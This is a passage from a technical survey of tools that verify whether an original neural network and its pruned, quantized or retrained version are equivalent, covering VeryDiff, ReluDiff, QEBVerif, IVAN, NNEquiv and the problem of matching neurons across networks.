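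Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. The new networks were pruned versions of the old ones, and in some cases had received further training:

| Networks and property | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | VeryDiff's median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, epsilon-equivalence | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Digits, epsilon-equivalence | 352 | 175 | 517 |
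| Particle collisions, δ-top-1 equivalence | 77 | 18 | 325 |

The speedup on digits may be exaggerated because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time there on one preparatory step. The counts of proofs do not have this problem.

Teuber and colleagues consider the question settled for networks with similar weights. Their results show that VeryDiff has a clear advantage in proving equivalence, but α,β-CROWN proved about four-fifths as many aircraft cases. A modern general verifier is therefore far more useful here than one would expect from the self-equality test of 2020. α,β-CROWN also found more violations on the digit networks, 110 to VeryDiff's 62. An engineer who expects the networks to differ might reasonably start with the general verifier.

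The two approaches can also be combined. Teuber and colleagues suggest adding difference bounds to general verifiers. These verifiers often use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. They usually split on whether a unit is on or off. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead split on whether the difference d between two matched values is positive or negative. If d is positive, the difference after the ReLU must lie between 0 and d, which is tighter than the sloping bounds.

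The tool SABRE compares two runs of one network on slightly different inputs and checks that the outputs stay close. Both runs use the same weights, so the difference starts in the inputs, and the term for weight changes in the lock-step rule is always 0. Across 817 problems, SABRE outperformed tools that split on single units, which suggests that its splits could also help when comparing two versions of a network. This experiment alone doesn't establish that, because two versions also differ in their weights, so each layer adds a new difference.

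### Why top-1 equivalence does not benefit

Difference bounds made VeryDiff slower at proving top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues argue that this would happen with any such bounds, not just zonotopes.

Suppose the bounds show that no score changes by more than 0.1. The gap between any two scores then changes by at most 0.2. If the old network chooses cat over dog, all we know is that cat's score is at least as high as dog's:

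```
old gap ≥ 0      so      new gap ≥ 0 − 0.2 = −0.2
```

The new network might therefore choose dog. Reducing the possible change to 0.02 would not help, because the new gap could still be −0.02. The bounds are useful only if they show that the gap cannot shrink at all, which is unlikely after most edits.

A verifier can still prove top-1 equivalence from the bounds on each network's own scores. The proof is easy if both networks score "cat" well above every other class throughout the region, and computing the difference bounds then adds work for no benefit.

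δ-top-1 equivalence avoids this problem because the old network's confidence guarantees a margin. At 90% confidence the margin is about 2.2, so a change of 0.2 cannot reverse the choice. For particle-collision networks and a threshold of 99%, difference bounds made some proofs up to 677 times faster. The benefit shrank as the threshold approached 100%.

### When the new network also rounds its results

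ReluDiff and NeuroDiff can handle quantized weights, but they assume that both networks compute with them in the same way. Many quantized networks also round the output of every hidden unit, so that a chip can use whole-number arithmetic throughout. Zhang and colleagues extended the lock-step rule to cover this:

```
new difference  =  old difference × new weight
                +  old value × change in weight
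                +  change in the added constant
                ±  half a rounding step
```

In the small example, hidden values are multiples of 1/4, so rounding can introduce an error of up to 1/8 at each hidden unit. Over the region considered, quantizing only the weights changes the output by at most 0.044, while quantizing everything changes it by up to 0.067. A tool that ignored the rounding could therefore certify a limit on the output change that the fully quantized network exceeds.

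Even the inputs differ slightly in this example. The two networks use different scales, so an input of 9 becomes 9/15 in the original and 9/16 in the quantized one. The difference therefore starts at a small negative number instead of 0. Mutual summaries can also relate two program runs whose inputs differ, whereas RVT requires equal inputs.

The activation step also has more cases. A quantized unit cannot output more than the largest number its bits can represent, so its output is cut off at the top as well as at 0. An input range has six possible positions: it can lie below, between or above these two limits, or cross the lower one, the upper one or both. Combined with the three states of an ordinary ReLU, this gives 18 cases instead of nine.

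If the difference bounds are too wide for a proof, QEBVerif translates the problem into mixed-integer linear programming, optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. An exact solver can then always decide the question, given enough time. Zhang and colleagues also give the solver the difference bounds for the hidden units. These bounds follow from the other constraints, but stating them explicitly helps on hard problems, much as a good relational invariant helps a program verifier.

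For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds the change in only the score of the class that the original network predicts. This does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same, since another class's score could become higher.

### Analysing the networks separately again

In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) analyse the original and quantized networks separately and subtract the results only at the end, which is the older approach that ReluDiff was meant to replace. Goubault and Putot had already used zonotopes to track rounding errors in ordinary programs, so this method also has roots in program analysis.

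Their analysis treats rounding and cutting off as a single step, which needs one fresh symbol instead of two. A more precise version adds constraints that exclude impossible values, such as a negative output from a ReLU. Debbas and colleagues compared this version with the most precise form of QEBVerif's lock-step analysis, without its exact solver. They used ten aircraft networks, hidden values of 6, 8 or 10 bits, and five regions around one input. The table gives the average width of the bounds on the output difference, with the size of the region in steps of 1/256:

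| Each input may vary by | Separate analysis | Lock-step analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Separate analysis does better on the two smallest regions and worse on the others. Each network's output hardly varies on a small region, which is probably why subtracting two separate ranges loses little precision there. On larger regions the ranges become wide, and following the difference directly works better.

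Which analysis works better also depends on the number of bits. On the second-smallest region with 6-bit values, separate analysis gave a width of 5.1, compared with 34.3 for lock-step analysis. With 10 bits, lock-step analysis was slightly better, at 2.8 compared with 3.7. Lock-step analysis relies on the networks being similar, and coarser rounding makes them less so.

Neither method gives useful guarantees on most of these regions. Paulsen and colleagues state that the scores of the aircraft networks lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so even a width of 1.4 is larger than the whole range. QEBVerif's exact solver could tighten the bounds, but it would take much longer.

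Debbas and colleagues also tested whether it helps to encode in the analysis that both networks receive the same input. They used the simpler version of their method, which takes about two milliseconds. The average width was 361.11 with separate symbols for the two inputs and 361.18 with shared symbols. The approximations in six hidden layers had apparently made the common input almost irrelevant by the time the analysis reached the output.

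## Why networks have no unchanged part to set aside

RVT, SymDiff and differential symbolic execution save work by replacing unchanged code with an uninterpreted function. ReluDiff, VeryDiff and the other tools for comparing networks do nothing similar. The usual explanation is that edits to programs are local and edits to networks are not. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, note that a program commit often affects only a small part of a big program, whereas most updates to a network change the weights in one or many layers. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

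1. Methods for programs save work by setting aside the parts they have proved equal.
2. An uninterpreted function can replace such a part only if both versions pass it exactly equal arguments.
3. Quantizing or retraining a network changes nearly every weight, and therefore nearly every value inside the network.

If all three are true, a network has no unchanged part to set aside. The argument is broadly right for quantized or fully retrained networks. It fails when some layers stay fixed, and it does not apply to every method for programs.

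### What a change affects

Program methods generally set equal parts aside, but product programs are the main exception. REVE, for example, keeps both loops in full and looks for an invariant that relates their variables, so it benefits from similarity without hiding any code. This is probably why lock-step analysis suits networks while shared symbols do not.

The other methods depend on knowing what an edit can affect. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), a paper on designing hardware and software for AI, includes a theorem about when a verifier may keep old proofs after a change. The verifier needs a complete record of which statements depend on which, with no cycles, and must recheck every changed statement and every statement that depends on one. The remaining proofs are still valid.

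The same rule is sound for networks, and the dependencies are easy to list because each unit depends on the units that feed it. In a fully connected network, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. A change to one weight in the first layer therefore affects one unit in that layer and every unit in later layers, so the rule requires the verifier to recheck almost everything.

In a program, RVT can stop a change from spreading by proving the old and new versions of a function equivalent. This seldom works after a network is quantized, because the affected units compute different values from the original ones.

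### Almost equal arguments

Suppose the last layers of a network, g, stay the same, while the first layer changes from 2.1x to 2x:

```
old:  g(2.1x)
new:  g(2x)
```

If we replace g with an uninterpreted function G, congruence applies only at x = 0, where the two arguments are equal. At x = 1 the solver may set G(2.1) to 0 and G(2) to a million, because congruence is the only constraint on G. A real network could not produce these values, because its output changes gradually with its input.

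A mutual summary in SymDiff could give the solver more information, for example that the results differ by at most 0.3 if the two arguments differ by at most 0.1. So although a plain uninterpreted function relates the results only when the arguments are exactly equal, not every summary of unchanged code has this limit.

Exactly equal values also occur in networks whose weights have changed. For x between 0 and 1, both of these units always output 0:

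```
old:  max(0, 2.1x - 5)
new:  max(0, 2x - 5)
```

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) calls a unit stable if it stays on, or stays off, for every input the verifier is considering. A verifier can ignore a unit that is stably off in both versions, as ReluDiff does, but this only removes units that contribute nothing to the output. A unit that is stably on in both versions usually outputs a different value in each.

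### How far a few changed weights spread

Retraining can change every weight. Quantization changes most of them, although rounding to whole numbers leaves a weight of exactly 2 unchanged. Pruning often changes only a few weights, but even then nearly every value the network computes can change.

Suppose each layer has 200 units, each unit has 200 inputs, and an engineer removes 1% of the weights at random. The chance that a unit in the first layer keeps all its weights is

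```
0.99^200  =  about 0.13
```

On average, about 27 of the 200 units in the first layer are unchanged. Each unit in the second layer also receives the outputs of the other 173, so its value will usually change even if it keeps all its own weights. Real pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least, which makes the changes smaller, but congruence does not apply to small changes either.

The edits in the ARDiff benchmark changed 12% of the statements on average and still left plenty of common code to set aside. By contrast, pruning 12% of a network's weights at random would leave almost no unit with the same value in both versions, apart from units that are off.

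### Comparing networks path by path

Differential symbolic execution (DSE) runs into trouble with a single unit. Take these two versions, with x between 0 and 1:

```
old:  max(0, 2.1x - 1)
new:  max(0, 2x - 1)
```

The old unit switches on at x = 1/2.1, or about 0.476, and the new one at x = 0.5. Combining the paths gives

| Old unit | New unit | Inputs | Old output | New output | Largest difference |
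|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x ≤ 0.476 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0.476 < x ≤ 0.5 | 2.1x − 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| On | On | x > 0.5 | 2.1x − 1 | 2x − 1 | 0.1 |
| Off | On | none | | | |

DSE would report that the outputs differ for every x above 0.476, which is more than half the region. For partition-effects equivalence, it would report every path, since neither threshold in the old version matches the one in the new version. Both reports are correct, but neither helps an engineer who rounded the weight on purpose and wants to know whether the output moved by more than 0.1.

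Hiding the common code makes the comparison less precise. The function max(0, ·) is the same in both versions, so DSE could replace it with a symbol R and compare R(2.1x − 1) with R(2x − 1). At x = 0.3 the arguments are −0.37 and −0.4. The solver may choose different values of R for these arguments, although both units actually output 0.

We could instead use DSE to check whether the outputs on each pair of paths differ by more than 0.1. That works well for this unit because there are only four pairs and each output is a simple formula. The remaining problem is that a larger network has many more paths.

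Activation patterns take the place of program paths. A network with n units can have up to 2^n of them, but often far fewer can occur. For a first layer of 50 units, 2^50 is about 10^15, but with only five inputs, at most about 2.4 million patterns can occur. On a small input region, most units may be stable, and if only ten can switch, there are at most 1,024 patterns.

The more important difference is that a program skips the branches it does not take, so an edit to skipped code cannot affect that run, whereas a network computes every unit on every input. A unit that is off is the nearest thing to skipped code, because changes to its outgoing weights have no effect while it stays off. But whether it is off depends on its incoming weights, which may have changed too.

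DiSE saves work by not exploring both sides of branches that the edit cannot affect. A network with a single hidden layer allows a similar saving if only one hidden unit has changed. The contributions of all the other units cancel when we subtract one output from the other, so we need to compare only the two versions of the changed unit. In a deeper network, the changed unit feeds the next layer and moves the point at which each unit there switches on. Quantization and retraining also change far more than one unit, so we cannot follow a small group of activation patterns and ignore the rest.

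### A bound instead of equality

Congruence has a counterpart for values that are almost equal. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

```
‖g(a) − g(b)‖  ≤  L · ‖a − b‖
```

Suppose the first layers of two networks produce values that differ by at most d, and the remaining layers are the same in both. If the remaining layers have Lipschitz constant L, the networks' outputs differ by at most L times d. When d is 0, the outputs are equal, as congruence requires.

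For example, suppose the unchanged layers have Lipschitz constant L = 8 and the values entering them differ by at most 0.05. The outputs then differ by at most 0.4, which proves epsilon-equivalence for ε = 0.5 but not for ε = 0.1. To prove it for ε = 0.1 this way, the values entering those layers would have to agree to within 0.0125.

A constant for one layer is easy to find. If we measure differences by the maximum norm, we add up the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights and take the largest sum. A unit with weights 1.5 and −0.5 gives a sum of 2. The ReLU cannot increase a difference, so it has constant 1. For several layers, we multiply their constants.

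This multiplication is why the bound grows with depth. If ten unchanged layers each have constant 2, the product is 2^10, or 1,024, so a difference of 0.01 at the start could become 10.24 at the end. If the layers have changed too, each one also adds a new difference. Suppose every layer adds at most 0.01:

```
after layer 1:    0.01
after layer 2:    2 · 0.01 + 0.01  =  0.03
after layer 3:    2 · 0.03 + 0.01  =  0.07
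...
after layer 10:   10.23
```

With a constant of 0.5 per layer, the bound would stay below 0.02 at any depth. Depth is therefore harmful only if the constants are large. However, the sum of the absolute weights can easily exceed 1 in a layer with hundreds of inputs per unit.

The real difference may be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the next layer computes h1 − h2, and the edit raises both h1 and h2 by 0.05. The result does not change, but the layer has Lipschitz constant 2, so the bound allows a change of 0.1. The lock-step rule can avoid this overestimate because it keeps a separate difference bound for each unit and uses the signs of the weights. Approximation errors still grow with depth, and Paulsen and colleagues note that the growth is sometimes exponential.

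A constant for the whole network also has to cover inputs where the output changes unusually fast. Global robustness, the property that SABRE checks, is more flexible. Under Fukuda and colleagues' definition, whenever two inputs in a given box differ by at most ε, a chosen output must differ by at most δ. If an unchanged group of layers has this property, the property can serve as a contract for those layers, much like a mutual summary. A team could prove it once and reuse it for every later change to the layers before them, provided the box contains all the values that both the old and the new versions of those earlier layers can produce.

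### Circuits have no branches either

Digital circuits are a good test of whether the problem comes from a lack of control flow. A circuit without memory computes every gate on every input, so it has no paths to skip. Yet tools that compare circuits still set equal parts aside, using a method called SAT sweeping.

*Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) describes how a tool finds and merges equal signals in two circuits. The tool first runs both circuits on random inputs and records which internal signals always agree. For each candidate pair a and b, it then uses a SAT solver, which handles formulas of true-or-false variables, to check whether a can be 1 while b is 0, or the reverse. If neither is possible, the signals are equal on every input, so the tool removes one and connects the gates that used it to the other.

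Consider two small circuits with inputs a, b and c:

```
old:  s = a xor b;                        out = s and c;
new:  t = (a or b) and not (a and b);     out = c and t;
```

The signals s and t are each 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Once the solver has proved that s and t are equivalent, the tool merges them. Both outputs are then the AND of the same two signals, so the tool no longer needs to consider how either circuit computes s or t. According to the 2018 paper, two circuits often share many equivalent signals, and finding them makes it much easier to prove the whole circuits equivalent.

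Sweeping closely resembles RVT's work on a call graph. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) presents HybridCEC, a tool that chooses either a SAT solver or exact simulation to check each pair of signals. When it merges a pair, it goes through the remaining pairs from inputs to outputs and immediately merges any that have the same structure. In *A Semi-Tensor Product based Circuit Simulation for SAT-sweeping* (2023), whenever a check fails because the solver finds an input that separates two signals, the tool simulates the circuit on that input to rule out other false candidates.

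Circuits therefore show that a tool can set parts aside even when there are no branches. The two versions of a circuit have equal parts because engineers redesign it to compute exactly the same function, and many of its internal signals stay the same. Quantization is only meant to keep the function close to the original. A tool could sweep two networks for units with equal outputs, but after quantization or retraining it would usually find few besides those that are always off.

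Building the quantized networks as circuits and sweeping those would not help much, because close numbers can have very different bits. In eight-bit binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so adding one to 127 flips every bit.

### Frozen layers and adapters

Many engineers retrain only part of a network. For a new task, they may freeze the weights of the early layers and train only the last one or two layers. The premise that nearly every weight changes is then false, and we can set the frozen part aside.

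An unchanged beginning is the easy case. Both versions receive the same input, so the frozen layers produce exactly the same values h. Congruence applies, and we have to compare only the layers that follow. Suppose these are

```
old:  2.1h
new:  2h
```

We still need to know which values h can take. If h is an uninterpreted function of the input, it can be any number, and the difference has no limit. If we instead compute that h lies between 0 and 3, the difference is at most 0.3. This over-approximation of h remains valid however often the team retrains the last layers.

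Ugare and colleagues prove a related result for a network in which only the last layer has changed. They consider a property of a single network, such as "this output is never negative", and suppose a verifier has already proved it for the old version. The old proof leaves a margin m, which is how far the computed lower bound lies above zero. In simplified form, the same proof steps also work for the new version if

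```
size of the weight change  ≤  m / (c · r)
```

Here r is the largest size of the values entering the last layer, and c depends on the property. With m = 0.6, c = 1 and r = 12, the limit is 0.05. A change of that size can lower the bound by at most 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, which equals the margin.

Unchanged layers at the end of a network are harder to exploit, because the changed layers before them pass them slightly different values. A Lipschitz bound is one way to handle this, and a template is another. A template is a box of values at some layer for which a verifier has already proved the property through all the remaining layers. Das and colleagues study templates that save work when a verifier checks many similar queries about one network. For each new query, the verifier computes the possible values at the template's layer and can stop there if they all lie inside the box.

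The same reasoning works when a team changes only the layers before the template. The remaining layers are the same, so the old proof about the box still holds. The verifier only has to analyse the changed layers and check that their values stay inside the box. Unlike congruence, this check does not require the values to equal the old ones.

The savings depend on where the template is. If it comes after layer 8 of 10 and covers 90% of the questions, the verifier avoids at most 90% of the last two layers' work, or 18% of the total. A template after layer 2 with the same coverage could avoid up to 72%. But Das and colleagues found that templates in early layers usually cover fewer questions. To cover a question, a template must let a unit switch whenever the question allows it, and a template that lets many units switch is often too imprecise to prove anything.

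The experiments with the tool FastCert covered 750,000 questions per network, on networks that classify digits and small photographs. An existing method with templates at fixed layers was up to 1.91 times as fast as verification without templates, but up to 14% slower when the templates rarely matched. FastCert tests a sample of questions first and uses templates only where they are likely to help. It was 1.13 times as fast as the existing method on average. These experiments reused proofs on unchanged networks, so they do not measure how well templates work after an edit.

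Adapters also leave the original weights alone. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while freezing the rest of the network. In a layer with frozen weights W, the adapter adds a term:

```
old:  W·h
new:  W·h + A·h
```

If W is 2 and the adapter A is 0.1, the layer's output changes from 2h to 2.1h even though W stays the same. Adapters in every layer can change nearly every computed value without changing any original weight. If only the last layer has an adapter, everything before that adapter is unchanged. Congruence therefore depends more on where the first change occurs than on how many weights are frozen.

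### Reusing the old proof's cases

Even when every layer has changed, some tools reuse the old proof's division of the problem into cases and check each case again on the new network.

Ugare and colleagues built the tool IVAN for this purpose. It takes a property of the old network, such as robustness around an image, and tries to prove the same property of the new network faster than a verifier could from scratch. It does not compare the two networks' outputs, and it requires both networks to have the same architecture.

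IVAN works with branch and bound, which usually splits on whether a unit is on or off. The splits form a tree whose leaves are the final cases.

The tree remains valid for the new network because a unit is always either on or off, whatever its weights are. Together, the leaves therefore still cover every input. IVAN makes use of the tree in three ways:

- It starts from the old leaves, which saves the analyses that led to them.
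- It removes splits that did little to improve the old proof.
- When it needs new splits, it prefers units that were useful in the old proof.

In one IVAN example, proving a property of a network with four ReLUs from scratch takes nine analyses. The tree has five leaves, so starting from them takes five. After IVAN removes one unhelpful split, three are enough. IVAN checks every leaf on the new network and splits any leaf that fails. A poor tree can therefore waste time but cannot cause a false proof, much like a bad alignment guess in Churchill and colleagues' method for machine code.

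On networks for digits and photographs, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast, by the geometric mean, as a verifier that started from scratch. On aircraft collision avoidance networks, it was 3.8 times as fast. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because IVAN cut a tree from 345 nodes to 28. The benefit was smaller with coarser rounding. Across the five networks for digits and photographs, total speedups ranged from 1.87 to 4.43 with 16-bit weights and from 1.25 to 2.02 with 8-bit weights.

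Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was faster than verifying from scratch on all five networks, by factors of 1.29 to 1.97. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five, because the splits that suited the old network did not suit the new one.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a later tool that checks the old leaves in a different order. It starts with the leaves most likely to contain a violation, because finding one proves the property false and ends the check. In tests on 1,445 problems with 15 pruned or quantized networks, Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when the property was false. When the property was true, both tools had to check every leaf and took about the same time.

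Olive's results also show that a little more pruning can make reuse much slower than a fresh start. On two photograph networks, both tools were faster than a fresh start when the new version had lost up to 3% of its weights. At 7% they took roughly 8 to 14 times as long, and at 12% about 30 to 50 times as long. But on two smaller digit networks they were still faster at 12%, so there is no single safe amount of pruning. A team could limit the slowdown by running a fresh verification alongside the incremental one and stopping both when either finishes.

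Solvers for programs and circuits often keep facts learned during one proof and apply them in the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks by recording conflicts, which are combinations of on and off units for which the verifier has ruled out any violation. If a later question covers a smaller input region or a smaller set of forbidden outputs, the conflict still holds and the verifier can skip that combination. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

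The guarantee requires both questions to be about the same network, because even a small change to a weight can invalidate a conflict. Consider two units:

```
unit 1:  max(0, 2x - 1)     on when x > 0.5
unit 2:  max(0, 1 - 2x)     on when x < 0.5
```

The two units can never both be on, so a verifier may record that combination as a conflict. If retraining changes the first unit to max(0, 2.1x − 1), it switches on at about 0.476, and both units are on for inputs between 0.476 and 0.5. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip those inputs and could miss a violation there. IVAN avoids this by carrying over only the division into cases, but it has to analyse every case again.

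## Which neuron corresponds to which

Tools for comparing programs usually pair functions by name and parameter types, which most edits don't change. Neurons have no names, so ReluDiff and VeryDiff pair them by their position in the layer. This works if an engineer made the new network by adjusting the weights of the old one. Otherwise, neurons in the same position may not correspond, because the order of neurons in a hidden layer doesn't affect what the network computes.

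### Reordering a layer changes nothing

Consider a network with one hidden layer, W2 · ReLU(W1 · x). Each hidden unit has a row of incoming weights in W1 and a column of outgoing weights in W2. If we reorder the rows and the columns in the same way, every unit keeps its own weights and simply moves to another place. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, give a one-line proof, in which the matrix P does the reordering and Pᵀ reverses it:

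```
W2 · Pᵀ · ReLU(P · W1 · x)  =  W2 · Pᵀ · P · ReLU(W1 · x)  =  W2 · ReLU(W1 · x)
```

The first step is valid because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so we can reorder the units before or after it with the same result. This property is called permutation symmetry. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) shows that the number of possible orders is the product of the factorials of the layer widths. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units has about 10^316 reordered copies that compute the same function.

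A small example shows what this does to lock-step analysis. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the new network be the old one with its two hidden units swapped:

| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | max(0, x), outgoing weight 1 | max(0, −x), outgoing weight −1 |
| Unit 2 | max(0, −x), outgoing weight −1 | max(0, x), outgoing weight 1 |
| Output | max(0, x) − max(0, −x) | −max(0, −x) + max(0, x) |

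Both networks return x, so the true difference is 0. If we bound each network separately, every hidden unit lies in [0, 1] and each output lies in [−1, 1]. Subtracting the output intervals gives [−2, 2].

Now pair the units by position, as Paulsen and colleagues do in ReluDiff. Both versions of unit 1 lie in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 1], and the same is true of unit 2. The lock-step rule multiplies this difference by the new weight and adds the old value times the change in weight:

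```
unit 1:   (-1) · [-1, 1]  +  (-2) · [0, 1]   =   [-3, 1]
unit 2:     1  · [-1, 1]  +    2  · [0, 1]   =   [-1, 3]
sum:                                             [-4, 4]
```

The wrong pairing gives bounds twice as wide as no pairing. VeryDiff's zonotopes have the same problem. Applying the rules of Teuber and colleagues by hand gives [−1, 1] for separate zonotopes and [−3, 3] for the differential zonotope.

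If we swap the new units back, every difference is 0 and so is the result. We can also keep the wrong pairing and split the input range at 0. Each unit is then either on or off throughout each piece, and ReluDiff can calculate that the difference is exactly 0. Two pieces are enough here, but a large network could need far too many.

ReLU networks have another symmetry that causes similar trouble. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. For example, max(0, 2x) and 2 · max(0, x) each have one unit, so only one pairing is possible, but the lock-step rule gives [−2, 4] where separate intervals give [−2, 2].

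### When positions can be trusted

Lock-step methods require both networks to have the same number of layers, with each layer corresponding to the one at the same depth. The paired weights should also be similar, though the degree of similarity can vary.

Corresponding layers can have different widths, because a tool can pad the narrower one with rows of zeros. Paulsen and Wang treat pruning in much the same way. They set the weight of a removed connection, or all the incoming weights of a removed unit, to zero. When a tool pads a pruned layer, the row of zeros has to go where the removed unit was. Suppose a layer has units A, B and C, and pruning removes B. If the engineer stores the new layer as A and C, the row should go between them. If the tool adds it at the end instead, it compares the old B with the new C.

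How well the assumptions hold depends on how the engineer made the new network:

| Origin of the new network | Same depth | Position identifies the unit | Similar weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Yes, if no layer is removed | Yes, with padding in the right place | Usually, if pruning is light |
| Retraining from the old weights | Yes | Usually | Depends on how far training moves them |
| Training from a new seed | Yes, if the design is the same | No | No, unless matching the units reveals it |
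| Distillation into a smaller network | Often not | No | No |

Retraining starts with every unit in its old role and changes the weights in small steps. The longer retraining continues, the less certain we can be that each unit still has the same role.

Training treats all the units in a layer alike, so the random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed, determine which unit learns which feature. Bürgin and colleagues explain that two training runs often produce much the same features in a different order. Paulsen and Wang suggest using NeuroDiff on networks with the same design but slightly different training data. This is plausible if both runs start from the same weights, but with different seeds the tool would compare unrelated units.

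In distillation, engineers train a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The student may have fewer layers, and one of its neurons may replace several in the larger network. The two networks' outputs can be close even when there is no sensible one-to-one pairing of their neurons.

### What happens as the weights move apart

Teuber and colleagues (2021) tried ReluDiff on aircraft networks with shortened weights and on retrained ones. Paired weights differed on average by about 0.00009 in the networks with shortened weights and by 0.48 in the retrained ones. ReluDiff verified the networks with shortened weights quickly. On the retrained networks it was slow even with loose tolerances, and it could not prove epsilon-equivalence for ε = 0.05 or less.

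This could be because the units kept their roles while their weights changed a lot, or because they exchanged roles, so that ReluDiff compared the wrong ones. Reordering the units before the test could have separated these explanations, but the experiment did not include that step.

In later experiments with VeryDiff, the benefit of pairing neurons by position declined more gradually. Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from digit networks and retrained them to recover their accuracy. VeryDiff proved epsilon-equivalence in 484 cases with the differential zonotope and 106 without it. Pairing by position was therefore still useful after retraining. The gain was smaller than the fifteenfold gain on digit networks that had lost 5% of their units and were not retrained, but the two sets of tests also differed in other ways.

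Tracking the difference between two networks is not always worth the effort, even when one is a pruned version of the other. On aircraft networks with 5% to 30% of their units removed, the differential zonotope raised the number of proofs only from 149 to 150, and the typical proof took slightly longer. These networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input region may work well enough without the differential zonotope.

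The clearest measurements come from small networks that distinguish two varieties of rice. Teuber and colleagues pruned some of these networks, pruned and retrained others, and then tested δ-top-1 equivalence. They compared the speedup from the differential zonotope with the absolute difference between the two networks' weight matrices. When that difference was below 20, the median speedup was over 100, and some speedups exceeded 1,000. The differential zonotope helped most at differences below 100 and much less above that. For the retrained networks, it added only eight proofs to the 339 that VeryDiff could find with or without it.

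The benefit also depended on depth, and was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two in both the rice and particle-collision tasks. Teuber and colleagues attribute this partly to larger weight differences and partly to approximation errors that build up from layer to layer. They therefore suggest that teams that plan to verify equivalence make their networks wider instead of deeper.

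### Comparing networks without pairing units

If no pairing is available, a tool can compare only the inputs and outputs. NNEquiv (Teuber et al., 2021) does this with star sets. A star set is like a zonotope, but it also allows linear constraints on its symbols, such as x ≥ 0.

NNEquiv passes a star set through the old network. Whenever a ReLU could be either on or off for inputs in the set, it splits the set in two and adds a constraint to each part. It then passes the inputs in each final part through the new network, splitting again where necessary. Within each resulting piece, both outputs are exact linear formulas in the same symbols, so NNEquiv can subtract them and find the largest difference by linear programming.

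For the swapped units, the old network splits the range at 0:

```
x ≥ 0:   old = x − 0 = x,       new = −0 + x = x
x ≤ 0:   old = 0 − (−x) = x,    new = −(−x) + 0 = x
```

The difference is 0 in both pieces, and the calculation doesn't depend on the order of the units. The two networks can also have different numbers of layers, so the method is suitable for distillation.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so NNEquiv approximates some ReLUs and splits on them only if the proof fails. Across nine benchmarks, this and related improvements reduced the total time from 54,390 seconds to 1,553. A hypothetical version in which the right amount of splitting was always set in advance would have needed 635 seconds, which suggests that a better rule for choosing splits could cut the time by more than half.

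On the aircraft networks, NNEquiv proved epsilon-equivalence for ε = 0.05 where ReluDiff could not. NNEquiv took 167 and 327 seconds for two retrained networks, and 85 and 109 seconds for two smaller students. The mixed-integer method of Kleine Büning and colleagues timed out after three hours on three of these four pairs, but it was faster than NNEquiv on four of five pairs of digit networks. Teuber and colleagues had trained all the new networks in a way that made them likely to agree with the originals on part of the input space, so these results do not show how often ordinary retraining or distillation preserves equivalence.

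Star sets work worst when two networks are nearly identical. If a unit switches on at x = 0.5 in the old network and at x = 0.50001 in the new one, NNEquiv has to split at both points and check the tiny piece between them. These thin pieces add work and cause numerical errors in linear programming solvers. In one case, a solver returned very different maximum values for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before. NNEquiv therefore uses exact arithmetic to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it.

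The tests on pruned networks show how much less a tool can prove when it ignores similar weights. In their later paper, Teuber and colleagues report that NNEquiv proved 37 aircraft cases, about a quarter of VeryDiff's total, and no digit cases. But it found 103 violations on the digit networks, more than VeryDiff did.

### Matching the units first

A tool could also look for the right pairing before comparing the networks. Methods for this already exist because researchers want to merge networks by averaging their weights. Averaging by position fails for the swapped example, since the weights 1 and −1 average to 0 and the merged network returns 0 for every input. Real networks behave similarly. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) notes that mixing two networks' weights without reordering them generally causes a large loss of accuracy.

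Weight matching pairs units that have similar weights. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) gives each hidden unit a signature, which lists its incoming and outgoing weights, and looks for the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between signatures. In the swapped example the signatures are

```
old unit 1: ( 1,  1)      new unit 1: (-1, -1)
old unit 2: (-1, -1)      new unit 2: ( 1,  1)
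```

Pairing by position gives a distance of 8 for each pair, or 16 in total. The crossed pairing gives 0, so weight matching recovers the correct order.

Activation matching instead runs both networks on the same data and pairs the units whose outputs are most strongly correlated. *REPAIR* (2022) traces this method to work by Li and colleagues in 2015. For a single layer, both kinds of matching are assignment problems, like giving each of 100 workers one of 100 jobs at the lowest total cost. *Model Merging* (2026) points out that the Hungarian algorithm solves these in polynomial time, without trying every order. In a deeper network, reordering one layer also reorders the inputs of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on the order chosen for the others.

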